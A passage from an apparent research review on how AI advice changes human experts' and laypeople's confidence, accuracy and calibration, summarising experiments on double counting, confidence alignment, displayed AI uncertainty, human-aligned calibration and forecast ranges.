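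Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*. In their experiment, AI improved performance more for people with less ability. Among people of equal ability, it helped those with accurate beliefs about their own ability more, and people who had low ability and knew it gained the most. They estimate that if everyone judged their own ability accurately, AI would reduce inequality in performance nearly twice as much as it did. That estimate assumes that people whose beliefs were corrected would use advice as the well-calibrated participants did. Martin's later analysis of the chest X-ray data found a similar but much smaller advantage among radiologists, perhaps because professionals differ less in ability and have less to gain from an AI system that is only slightly better than they are.

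## Does confidence rise more than accuracy?

People use AI advice better when they can judge their own accuracy, but the advice can also change that judgment. The three views predict different changes. If AI advice mainly improves experts' judgment, their confidence and accuracy should rise by about the same amount. If experts double-count evidence they share with the AI, agreement with it will make them too sure. If they anchor on the AI's output, their confidence should move toward the AI's, which could make some of them less sure.

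Suppose a doctor is 90% sure of a diagnosis, and an AI system agrees but is only 70% sure. If the doctor treated the AI's opinion as independent evidence, then starting from even odds, they would multiply odds of 9 by odds of 2.33 and become about 95% sure. If they instead anchored on the AI's confidence, they would end up less than 90% sure.

### How much confidence agreement justifies

An expert should become more confident when an AI system agrees, because two judges with independent errors are seldom both wrong. Suppose a doctor and an AI system each answer 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and their errors are independent. Out of 100 questions, on average, both will be right on 49 and both wrong on 9. They agree on those 58 questions and are right on 49 of them, so the doctor's confidence should rise to 84%. On the other 42 questions only one of them is right, and the doctor has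 no reason to prefer either answer, so the doctor's confidence should fall to 50%.

Over all 100 cases, the doctor's average confidence should therefore stay at 70%. The doctor's accuracy will also stay at 70%, because choosing between two equally accurate sources doesn't improve it. If the AI were right 80% of the time, a doctor who followed it whenever they disagreed would also be right 80% of the time, and the doctor's average confidence should rise to 80%. When someone starts out calibrated and uses advice correctly, their average confidence rises exactly as much as their accuracy.

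When two judges share evidence, their agreement is a weaker sign that they are right. In the table, the doctor and AI are again each right 70% of the time, but the AI's answer sometimes repeats the doctor's because both rely on the same feature of an X-ray.

| How often the AI merely repeats the doctor | Cases in which they agree | Accuracy when they agree | Average confidence if the doctor assumes independence |
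|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 58% | 84% | 70% |
| In half of cases | 79% | 75% | 77% |
| Always | 100% | 70% | 84% |

As the overlap grows, the doctor and the AI agree more often, but each agreement is weaker evidence. A doctor who ignores the overlap is 84% sure after every agreement. In the middle row, ignoring it raises the doctor's average confidence to 77%, while accuracy stays at 70%.

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026), a theoretical paper, adds that people who trust an AI more lose more from double counting but also gain more from any new information it provides. Some distrust can therefore protect people when an AI mostly repeats what they already know.

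### Laypeople's confidence and accuracy

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, tested directly whether confidence rises more than accuracy. In an online experiment, 1,161 people answered ten yes-or-no questions that required reasoning from facts on Wikipedia, and gave the probability that each answer was right. They could then revise their answers and probabilities. Before doing so, one group saw a language model's answer, another saw both the answer and how confident the model was, and a control group reconsidered without seeing either. A bonus scheme rewarded people for stating their confidence honestly.

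| | Accuracy | Average confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second look only | 64.8% → 65.2% | 68.1% → 69.2% | 3.3 → 4.0 points |
| AI's answer | 63.0% → 69.0% | 66.7% → 77.7% | 3.7 → 8.7 points |
| AI's answer and confidence | 62.4% → 69.9% | 68.5% → 84.5% | 6.1 → 14.6 points |

The AI raised people's confidence about twice as much as their accuracy. In the bottom row, the models' own overconfidence explains part of the gap, since they were typically about 90% sure of answers that were right about 70% of the time. But people in the middle row never saw the models' confidence figures.

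People's overconfidence came mainly from the answers the models were less sure of. When a model was more than 90% sure, its answer raised people's accuracy by about 10 points without making them more overconfident. When it was less sure, it was right only about half the time, and its answer added 13 points of overconfidence without improving accuracy. People seem to have trusted these less reliable answers as much as the others. The models date from 2024, and the same rise in confidence would be easier to justify with a more accurate model.

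*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) reviews two experiments by Fernandes and colleagues, in which 246 and 452 people worked on logic problems from a law school admission test. In the first, people using a language model scored about 3 points above a reference level but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. People often overestimate their test scores without AI too, so this result shows that overconfidence remained despite better performance, but it doesn't show that the AI caused it.

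Confidence also rises on tasks with no single correct answer. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025), 300 people were asked to plan events such as a camping trip, and some were randomly given an AI-written plan. Seeing the plan raised people's confidence in the AI and in themselves. The researchers had deleted an important step from each AI plan, and people who relied on the advice tended to miss it. Participants rated their confidence from 1 to 7, so the experiment can't show how overconfident they were.

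### Confidence alignment

Working with an AI can change people's confidence even in answers they give before seeing its advice. In *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 270 American crowdworkers used eight facts about a person, including age, occupation and education, to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI and 40 alone again, each time stating their confidence on a scale from 51% to 100%. In the middle stage, they gave their own answer and confidence before seeing the AI's. The AI was right on 80% of its questions, and its confidence averaged 80.4%.

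Participants' confidence in their own answers moved toward the AI's, an effect called confidence alignment. Li and colleagues measured the distance between each person's average confidence and the AI's 80.4%. It shrank by 0.42 standard deviations when the AI was introduced. In the last stage, without the AI, it was still 0.30 standard deviations smaller than at the start. Both effects are modest, and the last stage followed immediately, so it provides little evidence about lasting change. The shift was similar whether the AI advised participants, shared the decision with them or decided while they watched.

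Some people who began more confident than the AI became less confident, so the AI didn't make everyone surer. But every group worked with the AI in the middle stage, so some of the change in confidence might have come from practice. People with unusually high or low confidence in one stage also tend to be closer to average in the next. The white blood cell experiment in *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* is stronger evidence that people pick up an AI's confidence, because all its groups had the same practice.

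The drift made calibration worse for most of the crowdworkers. They were right on about 64% of questions when they answered alone, and their accuracy didn't change across the three stages. In the middle stage, 201 of the 270 were overconfident but less confident than the AI. If one of them is right 64% of the time and moves from 70% to 75% confidence, their overconfidence grows from 6 points to 11. Another 25 were overconfident and more confident than the AI, so moving toward it improved their calibration. The remaining 44 were underconfident, and their calibration improved when they became more confident, as long as they didn't go far past their own accuracy.

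Confidence also became a poorer guide to who was good at the task. The correlation between people's confidence and accuracy was 0.17 in the first stage, 0.06 in the second and 0.03 in the third. The correlation was weak from the start, so the decline may be due to chance.

When the AI acted as an adviser, participants also gave a final answer after seeing its advice and stated their confidence in it. Their average confidence in these final answers differed from the AI's by only 3 points, compared with 8 points for their first answers. This level of confidence may have been about right. Participants' first answers agreed with the AI's on 69% of questions, more than the 58% expected if their errors were independent. A rough calculation from these averages suggests that participants were right about 82% of the time when they agreed with the AI, so 80% confidence was reasonable for those answers.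 The harm came from being similarly confident in answers they gave alone.

Half the participants learned after each question whether they had been right, and this feedback reduced the drift. Their confidence moved 0.32 standard deviations toward the AI's in the middle stage, compared with 0.53 for people without feedback. In the last stage, their confidence was no longer reliably closer to the AI's than at the start, while people without feedback still showed a shift of 0.41. Feedback probably helped by showing people how often they themselves were right.

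Among participants who used the AI as an adviser, those with worse calibration rejected more of its correct advice and had lower final accuracy. So people who adopt an AI's confidence may become less willing to take its advice.

People don't always shift their judgments toward those of a confident AI. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people moved further from the AI's judgment the more confidently it called a statement deceptive. They may have been reluctant to accuse someone of lying based on an AI's judgment.

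### When the AI's answers are almost always wrong

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether people become more confident even when an AI gives them wrong answers. In five experiments with 3,132 people recruited online, the researchers asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of a turtle. Participants could always decline to answer. The AI was almost always wrong, because such details seldom appear in the text that language models learn from.

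In three of the experiments, some participants gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". The table shows how often people declined to answer, with the rates for these participants in brackets.

| Experiment | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Live AI, on request | 36% | 6% |
| Saved AI answers, on request | 44% | 3% |
| Saved answers, with confidence ratings | 17% (21%) | 1% (2%) |
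| Saved answers, with reminders about the money | 32% (41%) | 2% (8%) |
| Saved answers, shown automatically | 35% (39%) | 1% (7%) |

Marcoccia and colleagues measured confidence only in the third experiment, on a scale from 0 to 100. With no money at stake, average confidence rose from 29.6 without AI to 75.9 with it, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. With money at stake, confidence rose from 37.7 to 73.5, and correct answers fell from 33% to 17%.

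The money made people somewhat more careful. They consulted the AI on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, and more of their answers were right. But the money hardly changed their confidence when they had AI advice. Under this payment scheme, people can expect to gain from answering only if their chance of being right is above 50%, so those with AI advice should have declined to answer far more often than they did.

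The gap between confidence and accuracy is so large because the researchers chose questions that the AI would get wrong. Participants didn't know that, and someone who believed the AI was usually right could reasonably have been 75% sure. The experiments show that people trust an AI a lot before they have any evidence of its accuracy, but they can't show whether people would be overconfident with an AI that is usually right.

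### When confidence rises less than accuracy

AI help can also leave people underconfident. In Cheatle and Banks (2026), *Accurate but Not Confident or Confident but Not Accurate?*, participants made diagnostic decisions with different kinds of support or none. Those who handed over both memory and judgment became underconfident, while those who handed over only the judgment became overconfident. Confidence matched accuracy best among people without support.

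*Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar shift toward underconfidence. The researchers randomly assigned 68 students to diagnose three written cases either with ordinary resources such as web searches or with those resources plus ChatGPT. Students with ChatGPT gave the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others, but their confidence was only slightly higher (7.0 out of 10, compared with 6.1).

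If we treat these ratings as probabilities, the students without ChatGPT were overconfident by 28 points and those with it were underconfident by 7. But the second group had also answered before using ChatGPT, and at that point they were overconfident by only 6 points. The 35-point difference between the groups therefore exaggerates how much ChatGPT changed the second group's confidence relative to their accuracy.

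Before the students used ChatGPT, their more confident diagnoses were also more often correct, but afterward there was no detectable relationship between confidence and accuracy. One case, a 20-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis, may explain much of the change. On their own, 73.5% of the students diagnosed her correctly, but ChatGPT usually suggested juvenile arthritis, and the share fell to 52.9% after they used it. With only three cases, the result may not hold more widely, but it is another reason not to judge calibration by average confidence alone.

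### Doctors' confidence

The evidence on doctors is less complete. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, ten radiology residents rated mammograms of 223 breasts. Four weeks later they rated them again, with the AI's output and their own first ratings in view. They changed their classification in 9.7% of the 2,230 readings and their confidence in 19.2%, raising it in 372 readings and lowering it in 57. The share of readings with confidence of 4 or 5 on a five-point scale rose from 70% to 81%, while exact agreement with two experts' consensus rose only from 46.6% to 47.6%.

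The difference between 19.2% and 9.7% isn't by itself evidence of overconfidence, because when an AI agrees with a doctor, only the doctor's confidence should change. The residents also put 82% of the breasts that the experts considered suspicious into a suspicious category, up from 72%, an improvement that exact agreement mostly doesn't measure.

In 325 readings, the residents changed only their confidence, and in 83% of these they said they did so because they trusted the AI over their initial judgment. This is worrying because the AI had analyzed only the ordinary mammograms, while the residents also had three-dimensional images. The AI's agreement justified some extra confidence if the AI made different mistakes from the residents, but less than agreement from a reader with separate evidence would have.

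No residents did the second reading without AI, so the study can't show how much of the change the AI caused. A second look may raise confidence by itself, and seeing their own earlier ratings may have reassured the residents. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, a second look alone raised laypeople's confidence by only about one point, but the effect may differ for doctors rereading mammograms a month later.

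*Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a 2021 study, gave 50 general practitioners information about skin lesions from a fictitious AI. On everyday cases, where the information was right, their accuracy rose by 13.2 points and their confidence by 12.7. When the information was wrong, correct diagnoses fell by 24 points, but confidence still rose by 5.7. Doctors who can't tell when the AI is wrong will gain confidence either way, so whether they become overconfident on average depends on how often it is wrong.

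Other studies of clinicians also report greater confidence. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a 2025 trial, at least 96% of clinicians agreed that the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence in their list of possible diagnoses. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a study of physicians and medical students, found a small increase in confidence. To show overconfidence, such studies would need to measure confidence and accuracy on the same scale.

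There is little evidence so far that doctors are more confident in the cases where an AI is more confident. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses averaged 7.82 when the AI showed high confidence and 7.69 when it was uncertain. Confidence rose more, by about 12%, when the AI's advice came with explanations, but these were added in a later phase, so practice may have contributed.

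*Development of an artificial intelligence bacteremia prediction model*, a 2023 study, comes closer to the measurement needed because it recorded probabilities. Twenty emergency physicians each estimated the chance of a bloodstream infection in 100 patients, before and after seeing an AI's prediction. The chance that they would give an infected patient a higher probability than an uninfected one rose from 64% to 70%. Their discrimination improved, but this measure depends only on the order of the probabilities. It would not change if the physicians doubled their estimated odds of infection for every patient, so it can't reveal overconfidence.

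Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had 13 family physicians conduct 260 simulated consultations. The physicians listed a correct diagnosis in about 75% of consultations with AI help and 62% of those without it. The trial measured accuracy, consultation time and satisfaction, but not how sure the physicians were of their diagnoses.

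### Ranges around an estimate

Very few experiments, if any, seem to have asked people for a range both before and after AI advice. Results for yes-or-no answers can't substitute for them, because the analysts Kelly and Mandel studied were overconfident when they gave ranges but underconfident when they answered true-or-false questions.

Theory suggests that people who ignore shared evidence will make their ranges too narrow. In the model by Amin and colleagues, such a person's expected squared error after advice is

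$$\frac{1}{T} + \frac{2\lambda\tau_A}{T^2}$$

Here $T$ is the combined precision of the person's prior knowledge, their own evidence and the AI's evidence, where precision is one divided by the variance of the error. The part of $T$ that comes from the AI's evidence is $\tau_A$, and $\lambda$ measures how much that evidence overlaps with the person's. The first term is the error the person expects, and the second is the additional error they overlook by treating the AI's evidence as independent of their own.

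Suppose the person's prior knowledge and own evidence each have a precision of 1, the AI's evidence has a precision of 2, and the overlap is 0.5. Advice reduces the person's squared error from 0.5 to 0.375, but they think it has fallen to 0.25. If their errors follow a bell curve, they will narrow an 80% range by 29% when they should narrow it by 13%, and the range will then contain the truth only about 70% of the time.

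Advice should sometimes widen an expert's range. If a manager expects sales of 90 to 110 and an AI predicts 140, at least one of the two forecasts is probably less reliable than the manager thought.

A range can get wider and still be too narrow. *Predictive Credit* (2026) examines forecasts of machine-learning results, not AI advice to people. The forecasts gave ranges meant to contain the truth 80% of the time. Fuller background information made the ranges about 21% wider, but they still contained the truth only about half the time. An experiment on advice would therefore have to record both how wide people's ranges are and how often they contain the truth.

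### An experiment that could settle the question

To test whether AI advice raises confidence more than accuracy, researchers would have professionals judge real cases with known outcomes, using a working AI system that makes errors at its natural rate. The professionals would state a probability for each case, then be randomly assigned either to see the AI's estimate or to take a second look without it. Researchers would subtract the change in accuracy from the change in confidence and compare the results with and without AI. The same calculation for the experiment by Sun and colleagues gives about 4 percentage points of added overconfidence when people saw only the AI's answer. With 2,000 cases in each condition and accuracy near 70%, the standard error of the difference in accuracy would be about 1.5 points, or somewhat more because each professional would judge many cases.

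The researchers would also separate cases where the professional and the AI agreed from cases where they disagreed. If professionals are 84% sure after agreement but right only 75% of the time, they are giving agreement too much weight. The most informative cases would be those where the AI agrees but is less confident than the professional. In these cases, the professional's confidence should rise if they are double counting and fall if they are anchoring.

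## Does showing the AI's own uncertainty help?

A common proposal for helping people know when to trust an AI system is to show a calibrated probability with each output. Suppose a doctor and an AI system are each right on 80% of yes-or-no cases, but the AI is right 95% of the time on half of the cases and 65% on the other half. If the AI shows only its answers, the doctor has no reason to prefer either answer when they disagree. If it also shows "95%" or "65%", the doctor can adopt its answers on the first half, keep their own on the second, and be right on 87.5% of cases.

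This works only if the doctor is as good on the AI's hard cases as on its easy ones, and if the displayed numbers are about right. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the language models' inflated confidence became more overconfident than people who saw only the answers. Even perfectly calibrated numbers may not be enough. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, by Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, starts from Vodrahalli and colleagues' finding that people sometimes decided better with uncalibrated probabilities than with calibrated ones.

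### How a calibrated number can mislead

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez assume that greater confidence, whether a person's own or the AI's, never makes that person less likely to act. A doctor who treats a patient when both the doctor and the AI are 70% confident of disease would also treat if both were 80% confident. The paper proves that in some situations anyone who behaves this way makes worse decisions than they could, even though the AI is perfectly calibrated and the person's own confidence rises with the true risk.

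Imagine 600 patients, 100 in each filled cell of this table. The doctor first judges disease unlikely, possible or likely, and then sees the AI's probability. (The layout follows the paper's proof, but the percentages are invented.)

| Doctor's first view | AI shows 40% | AI shows 50% | AI shows 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | 20 of 100 ill | no patients | no patients |
| Possible | 20 of 100 ill | 80 of 100 ill | no patients |
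| Likely | 80 of 100 ill | 20 of 100 ill | 80 of 100 ill |

The AI is perfectly calibrated. For example, 120 of the 300 patients to whom it gives 40% are ill. The doctor's judgment is also informative, since 20%, 50% and 60% of patients are ill in the three rows. But when the AI shows 50%, patients the doctor thinks are likely to be ill are ill much less often than those the doctor thinks are only possibly ill. This could happen if old scars on an X-ray look like disease to the doctor and partly mislead the AI too.

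The best policy is to treat only the three groups in which 80 of 100 are ill, which gives the right decision for 80% of patients. A doctor who follows the rule can't do this, because if they treat "possible" patients at 50%, they must also treat "likely" patients at 50%, most of whom are healthy. The best they can do is 70%. The doctor alone and the AI alone would each reach 60%, so the AI's advice still helps, but the doctor gets only half of the available benefit.

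Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call the missing property human-alignment. An AI's confidence is aligned with a person's if the event never becomes less frequent as either one's confidence rises while the other's stays the same or rises too. In symbols, if $A$ is the AI's confidence, $H$ is the person's confidence before seeing it, and $Y=1$ means that the event happens, then

$$P(Y=1 \mid A=a, H=h) \le P(Y=1 \mid A=a', H=h') \quad \text{whenever } a \le a' \text{ and } h \le h'$$

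The largest violation of this condition is called the maximum alignment error. In the table it is 60 percentage points, because the frequency of disease in the middle column falls from 80% to 20% when the doctor's view moves from "possible" to "likely". Some policy that follows the simple rule is the best possible if there are no violations, and close to the best if the violations are small. When all correct decisions are equally good and all errors equally bad, a maximum alignment error of 2 points lowers accuracy by at most 5 points.

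The paper calls people who follow the rule rational, which is debatable, since a doctor who knew the whole table would break the rule and do better. The argument is more convincing as a claim about what people can discover in practice, because few would think of trusting the AI's 40% more than its 50% for certain patients. The proof shows only that such situations exist, not how common they are.

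The proposed remedy is to calibrate the AI separately for each level of the person's own confidence, a form of multicalibration. In the example, the system would ask for the doctor's view before showing its number. For patients the doctor rates "likely", it would show 80% where it used to show 40%, and 20% where it used to show 50%. A doctor who treated everyone above 50% would now be right for 80% of patients.

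This requires enough past cases at each level of confidence, and the doctor has to commit to a judgment first. The AI's number then includes the doctor's opinion, so the doctor should adopt it unchanged. A doctor who averages it with their first estimate, as people often do with advice, would count their own opinion twice.

### Tests of alignment

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for misalignment in existing data from 471 Americans who made 15,063 predictions on four tasks. The tasks were to identify the period of a painting, detect sarcasm in online comments, recognize a city from a photograph, and predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The last three columns of the table show how often each judge gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen positive case than to a randomly chosen negative one.

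| Task | Maximum alignment error | People alone | People with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 1 point | 79.0% | 84.7% | 84.4% |
| Art | 6 points | 72.7% | 82.0% | 86.7% |
| Sarcasm | 22 points | 82.5% | 86.5% | 89.9% |
| Income | 30 points | 77.3% | 79.9% | 80.0% |

People with AI outperformed the AI itself only on cities, where alignment was best. The paper takes this as support for the theory, but the results on the other tasks don't fit it well. On income, where alignment was worst, people with AI almost matched the AI, and on art, where alignment was second best, they fell furthest behind it. Each task also had only about 32 different items. The data better support the assumption about behavior. The higher the AI's confidence, the more people raised their own, whatever they had thought at first.

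In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025), the same researchers then ran an experiment to change alignment directly, in which 703 people played a card game. In each of 24 rounds, players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the whole pile was red or black. They then saw a calibrated probability from an AI and could change their guess.

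The researchers changed the alignment by choosing which cards people saw. In one group, the visible cards were skewed in the same direction as the AI's error. If the pile was redder than the AI's probability implied, for instance, the visible cards tended to include too few reds. This group had a maximum alignment error of 20 points, compared with 6 points in a group that saw fairly drawn cards. When people's first guess was the less likely color, those in the better-aligned groups switched to the more likely one at least 15 percentage points more often.

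That is a large effect, but these groups differed in more than alignment. The AI is less likely to correct people when it errs in the same direction as their cards, however they respond to its confidence. A fourth group provides a cleaner test. Its cards were biased in the same way as the least aligned group's, but the researchers had recalibrated the AI's probabilities for each level of human confidence. The maximum alignment error fell from 20 to 12 points, and people ended up with the better guess about 2 percentage points more often. The evidence for this improvement was strong when their first guess had been right and weak when it had been wrong. Better alignment therefore seems to help, though the gain in this cleaner test was small.

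### When the AI's confidence is wrong

Experiments that vary the confidence an AI displays show that people take a good deal of notice of it, so its calibration matters. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with a simulated AI that was right on half of them. The AI labeled its confidence high, medium or low. People's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles where the AI's confidence was "calibrated" and by only 2 points where it was "miscalibrated".

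The study counted an answer as calibrated if it was right and the AI's confidence was high, or wrong and the AI's confidence was low. By the usual definition, an AI that is right on eight of ten answers to which it gives 80% confidence is well calibrated, but the two errors would count as miscalibrated in this study. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of an AI whose confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, which is closer to discrimination than to calibration. Each puzzle also came with the same advice for every participant, so differences between the puzzles may explain part of the result.

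Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, used the ordinary definition. They asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs, again first alone and then with an AI. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence differed between groups.

| AI's average confidence | Advice people adopted | Gain in people's accuracy |
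|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 40.5% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57.0% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 69.6% | 7.2 points |

A ten-point error in the AI's stated confidence, in either direction, removed more than a third of the benefit. People accepted more of the overconfident AI's wrong answers and rejected more of the underconfident AI's correct ones. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI recognized that it was overconfident, and only 29% of those with the underconfident AI recognized that it was underconfident.

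A second experiment, with another 126 people, tested whether telling participants about the AI's miscalibration would help. During practice, they learned whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident, saw after each photograph whether its answer was right, and received a summary of its performance. About three-quarters now recognized the miscalibration, but final accuracy did not improve. People with the overconfident AI followed fewer of its wrong answers but also rejected more of its right ones.

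Li and colleagues found that people who were warned about an overconfident AI and given feedback lost trust in its answers, although these were right as often as the calibrated AI's. If an AI is overconfident by ten points, it is more sensible to subtract about ten points from its stated confidence. Because people received both the warning and the feedback, we can't tell from the experiment which of them caused the distrust. Seeing an AI make mistakes may reduce trust even without a warning.

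*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* reports that an underconfident AI improved novices' later judgments by making them more cautious. This seems to conflict with the results above only because the two studies measured different things. An AI that understates its confidence can make an overconfident person more cautious and also lead them to reject some of its correct answers.

### Adjusting probabilities for how people use them

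Even if an AI is well calibrated, people may not act on its probabilities at face value. In Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, people making decisions give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. A standard formula for the weight given to a probability $p$ is

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

When $\gamma$ is 1, people use probabilities as stated, and lower values mean more distortion. If $\gamma$ is 0.73, for example, people treat 90% roughly as 80%, and 10% as 16%.

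Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2026), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, tested a display that corrects for this distortion. If people treat 90% as 80%, the system shows 90% when the model's probability is 80%. They compared it with several other displays, including the model's raw output and calibrated probabilities, in tasks about rain forecasts and loan approvals. Calibration alone hardly changed how closely people's actions followed the model's predictions. Adding the correction to calibrated probabilities significantly increased how closely they did so in both tasks. People's stated trust in the model was about the same with or without the correction.

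This is a reason to doubt that calibrating a model will by itself change what people do. It is weaker evidence that the correction improves decisions, because following a model more closely helps only when its advice is reliable. The correction looks risky for experts who must state probabilities. Prospect theory describes how people weigh probabilities when they choose, but they may still report the number they saw. If the display shows 90% for an event with an 80% chance, and a doctor writes 90% in the patient's record, the display has made the doctor overconfident. If people's own confidence also drifts toward the AI's, as in *As Confidence Aligns*, the harm could spread to judgments they make alone.

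### Learning what the AI's confidence means

Another approach is to leave the AI's stated confidence unchanged and let people learn from experience how to interpret it. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, March 2026) tested this with 200 people. On each of 50 trials, participants saw a cloud of colored dots for one second. They then saw an AI's judgment of which color was more common, along with its confidence, and guessed whether the AI was right. The two colors were in fact equally common, so people could succeed only by learning what the AI's confidence meant.

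The AI was right half the time in all four groups. Its confidence was a reasonable guide to its accuracy in one group and was too high or too low in two others. In the fourth, the AI was right more often when its confidence was low.

| AI's confidence | Correct guesses, trials 1–10 | Correct guesses, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
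| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

By the end, people read the overconfident and underconfident AIs about as well as the standard one. To describe what they had learned, Li and Steyvers used a model in which a person turns the AI's stated confidence $c$ into a belief $v$ about how likely it is to be right:

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w \log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

$b$ is the person's general trust in the AI, and $w$ is how strongly they respond to changes in its confidence. After each trial, both values shift in proportion to how wrong the person's belief was. At first, people typically believed that an AI showing 50% was right about 65% of the time. With the overconfident AI, average trust then fell from 0.62 to −1.9, while sensitivity rose from about 0.5 to nearly 3. These averages imply that when the AI showed 60%, people gave it about a 70% chance of being right at the start and about 32% at the end. The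 true figure was around 1%, so people had corrected their beliefs a great deal but still believed the AI too often.

Of the participants given the reversed AI, 44% never learned to interpret its confidence well, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. Most of them came to ignore its confidence instead of reversing it. This supports the theory of alignment's assumption that people struggle to discover a policy in which higher confidence should sometimes make them less willing to act.

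Participants learned immediately after every trial whether the AI had been right. Few experts get such feedback, and a radiologist may find out months later or never. The AI was also wrong on about 25 of the 50 trials, so people had plenty of errors to learn from. An AI that is right 95% of the time would make only two or three errors in 50 cases. The AI's confidence was also unusually informative, since someone who knew exactly how to interpret it could have guessed correctly 97% of the time. The experiment shows that people can learn to correct a miscalibrated display under nearly ideal conditions. But participants couldn't check the AI's answer for themselves, so the experiment can't show how they would combine what they had learned with their own evidence.

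Language models add another difficulty, because readers usually judge them from written answers. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that readers overestimate the accuracy of such answers, and more so when the explanations are long. A long explanation can therefore act like an uncalibrated statement of high confidence. If a model adds "70% confident" to three fluent paragraphs, the paragraphs may influence the reader more than the number.

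### Ranges shown with a forecast

For quantities such as sales or temperatures, an AI can show its uncertainty as a range. In 12 studies with 17,615 people, Gaertig and Simmons (*Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied ...*) found that people were more willing to follow a forecast when it came with a range, even though the range shows that the forecast could be wrong. Participants made their own predictions, mostly about sports scores, and then saw a best guess from a statistical model or a human adviser. Some also saw a range, such as a 75% chance that two football teams would score between 30 and 60 points in total.

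In 11 of the 12 studies, people followed advice that included a range more often than advice that didn't, and the difference was statistically significant in seven. The effect was small, about 3 percentage points in the sports studies. In a study about other people's preferences, participants chose the adviser's guess over their own 35% of the time without a range and 41% with one. Whether the range was meant to contain the answer 75% or 95% of the time made no difference.

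The extra persuasion was usually useful, because most of the advice was better than people's own predictions and they followed it less than half the time. But the ranges didn't help people tell good advice from bad. When Gaertig and Simmons gave some participants good advice and others partly random advice, adding a range had about the same effect on both groups. In another study, where all the advice was random and worse than people's own predictions, a range raised the share who followed it from 31% to 35%.

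In *Do We Use Relatively Bad (Algorithmic) Advice?*, Daschner and Obermaier (2025) conclude that showing a range instead of a single number may protect people from following bad forecasts, but that the protection weakens when the range becomes less informative. Daschner (2024), in *Essays on Trust, Behavior, and Decision-Making in the Human-Algorithm Interaction*, describes an experiment of this kind in which 221 people forecast demand for a product in two countries. An algorithm's advice missed by 2% for the first country, where people's own forecasts typically missed by 11%, and by 18% for the second, where their own missed by 7%.

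People who saw only a single number gave the good and the bad advice about the same weight. Those who saw a 70% range gave the good advice a similar weight but the bad advice about 0.2 less. Those who saw a 99% range disregarded both, with a median weight near zero, compared with nearly 0.6 for a single number. They lost the benefit of the good advice, and without a sensible reason, because the 70% and 99% ranges came from the same forecast. If forecast errors follow a bell curve, a 99% range is about two and a half times as wide as a 70% range because it has to contain the answer more often. People seem to have taken the width as a sign that the forecast was unreliable.

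The good advice always came first, and there was only one good forecast and one bad one, so something else about the second country may explain why people who saw the 70% range discounted the advice there. A stronger test would mix many good and bad forecasts in random order, with wider ranges when the algorithm is less reliable. It would also ask people for their own ranges. Participants in these experiments gave only single numbers, so we can't tell whether seeing an AI's uncertainty makes people more realistic about their own.

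## Does unaided judgment weaken or improve with use?

An expert who works with an AI system for years will sometimes have to judge without it, because the system is down, doesn't cover the case or needs checking. The expert may have lost a skill through lack of practice, and someone who trained with the system may never have acquired it. Either of them may also have learned from the AI and now judge better alone than they would have otherwise. Researchers need a record of experts' earlier performance to show that they lost a skill, and a comparison group of similar people who trained without AI to show that trainees never acquired it.

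Skill and calibration can also change separately. Suppose an expert gives half of all cases an 80% chance and the other half a 20% chance, and both figures are accurate. The table shows three possible outcomes after years of using an AI system.

| | Stated probabilities | What happens | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% and 20% | 80% and 20% | 0 | 0.16 |
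| Loses skill and knows it | 70% and 30% | 70% and 30% | 0 | 0.21 |
| Loses skill without noticing | 80% and 20% | 70% and 30% | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Keeps the skill but becomes overconfident | 90% and 10% | 80% and 20% | 0.01 | 0.17 |

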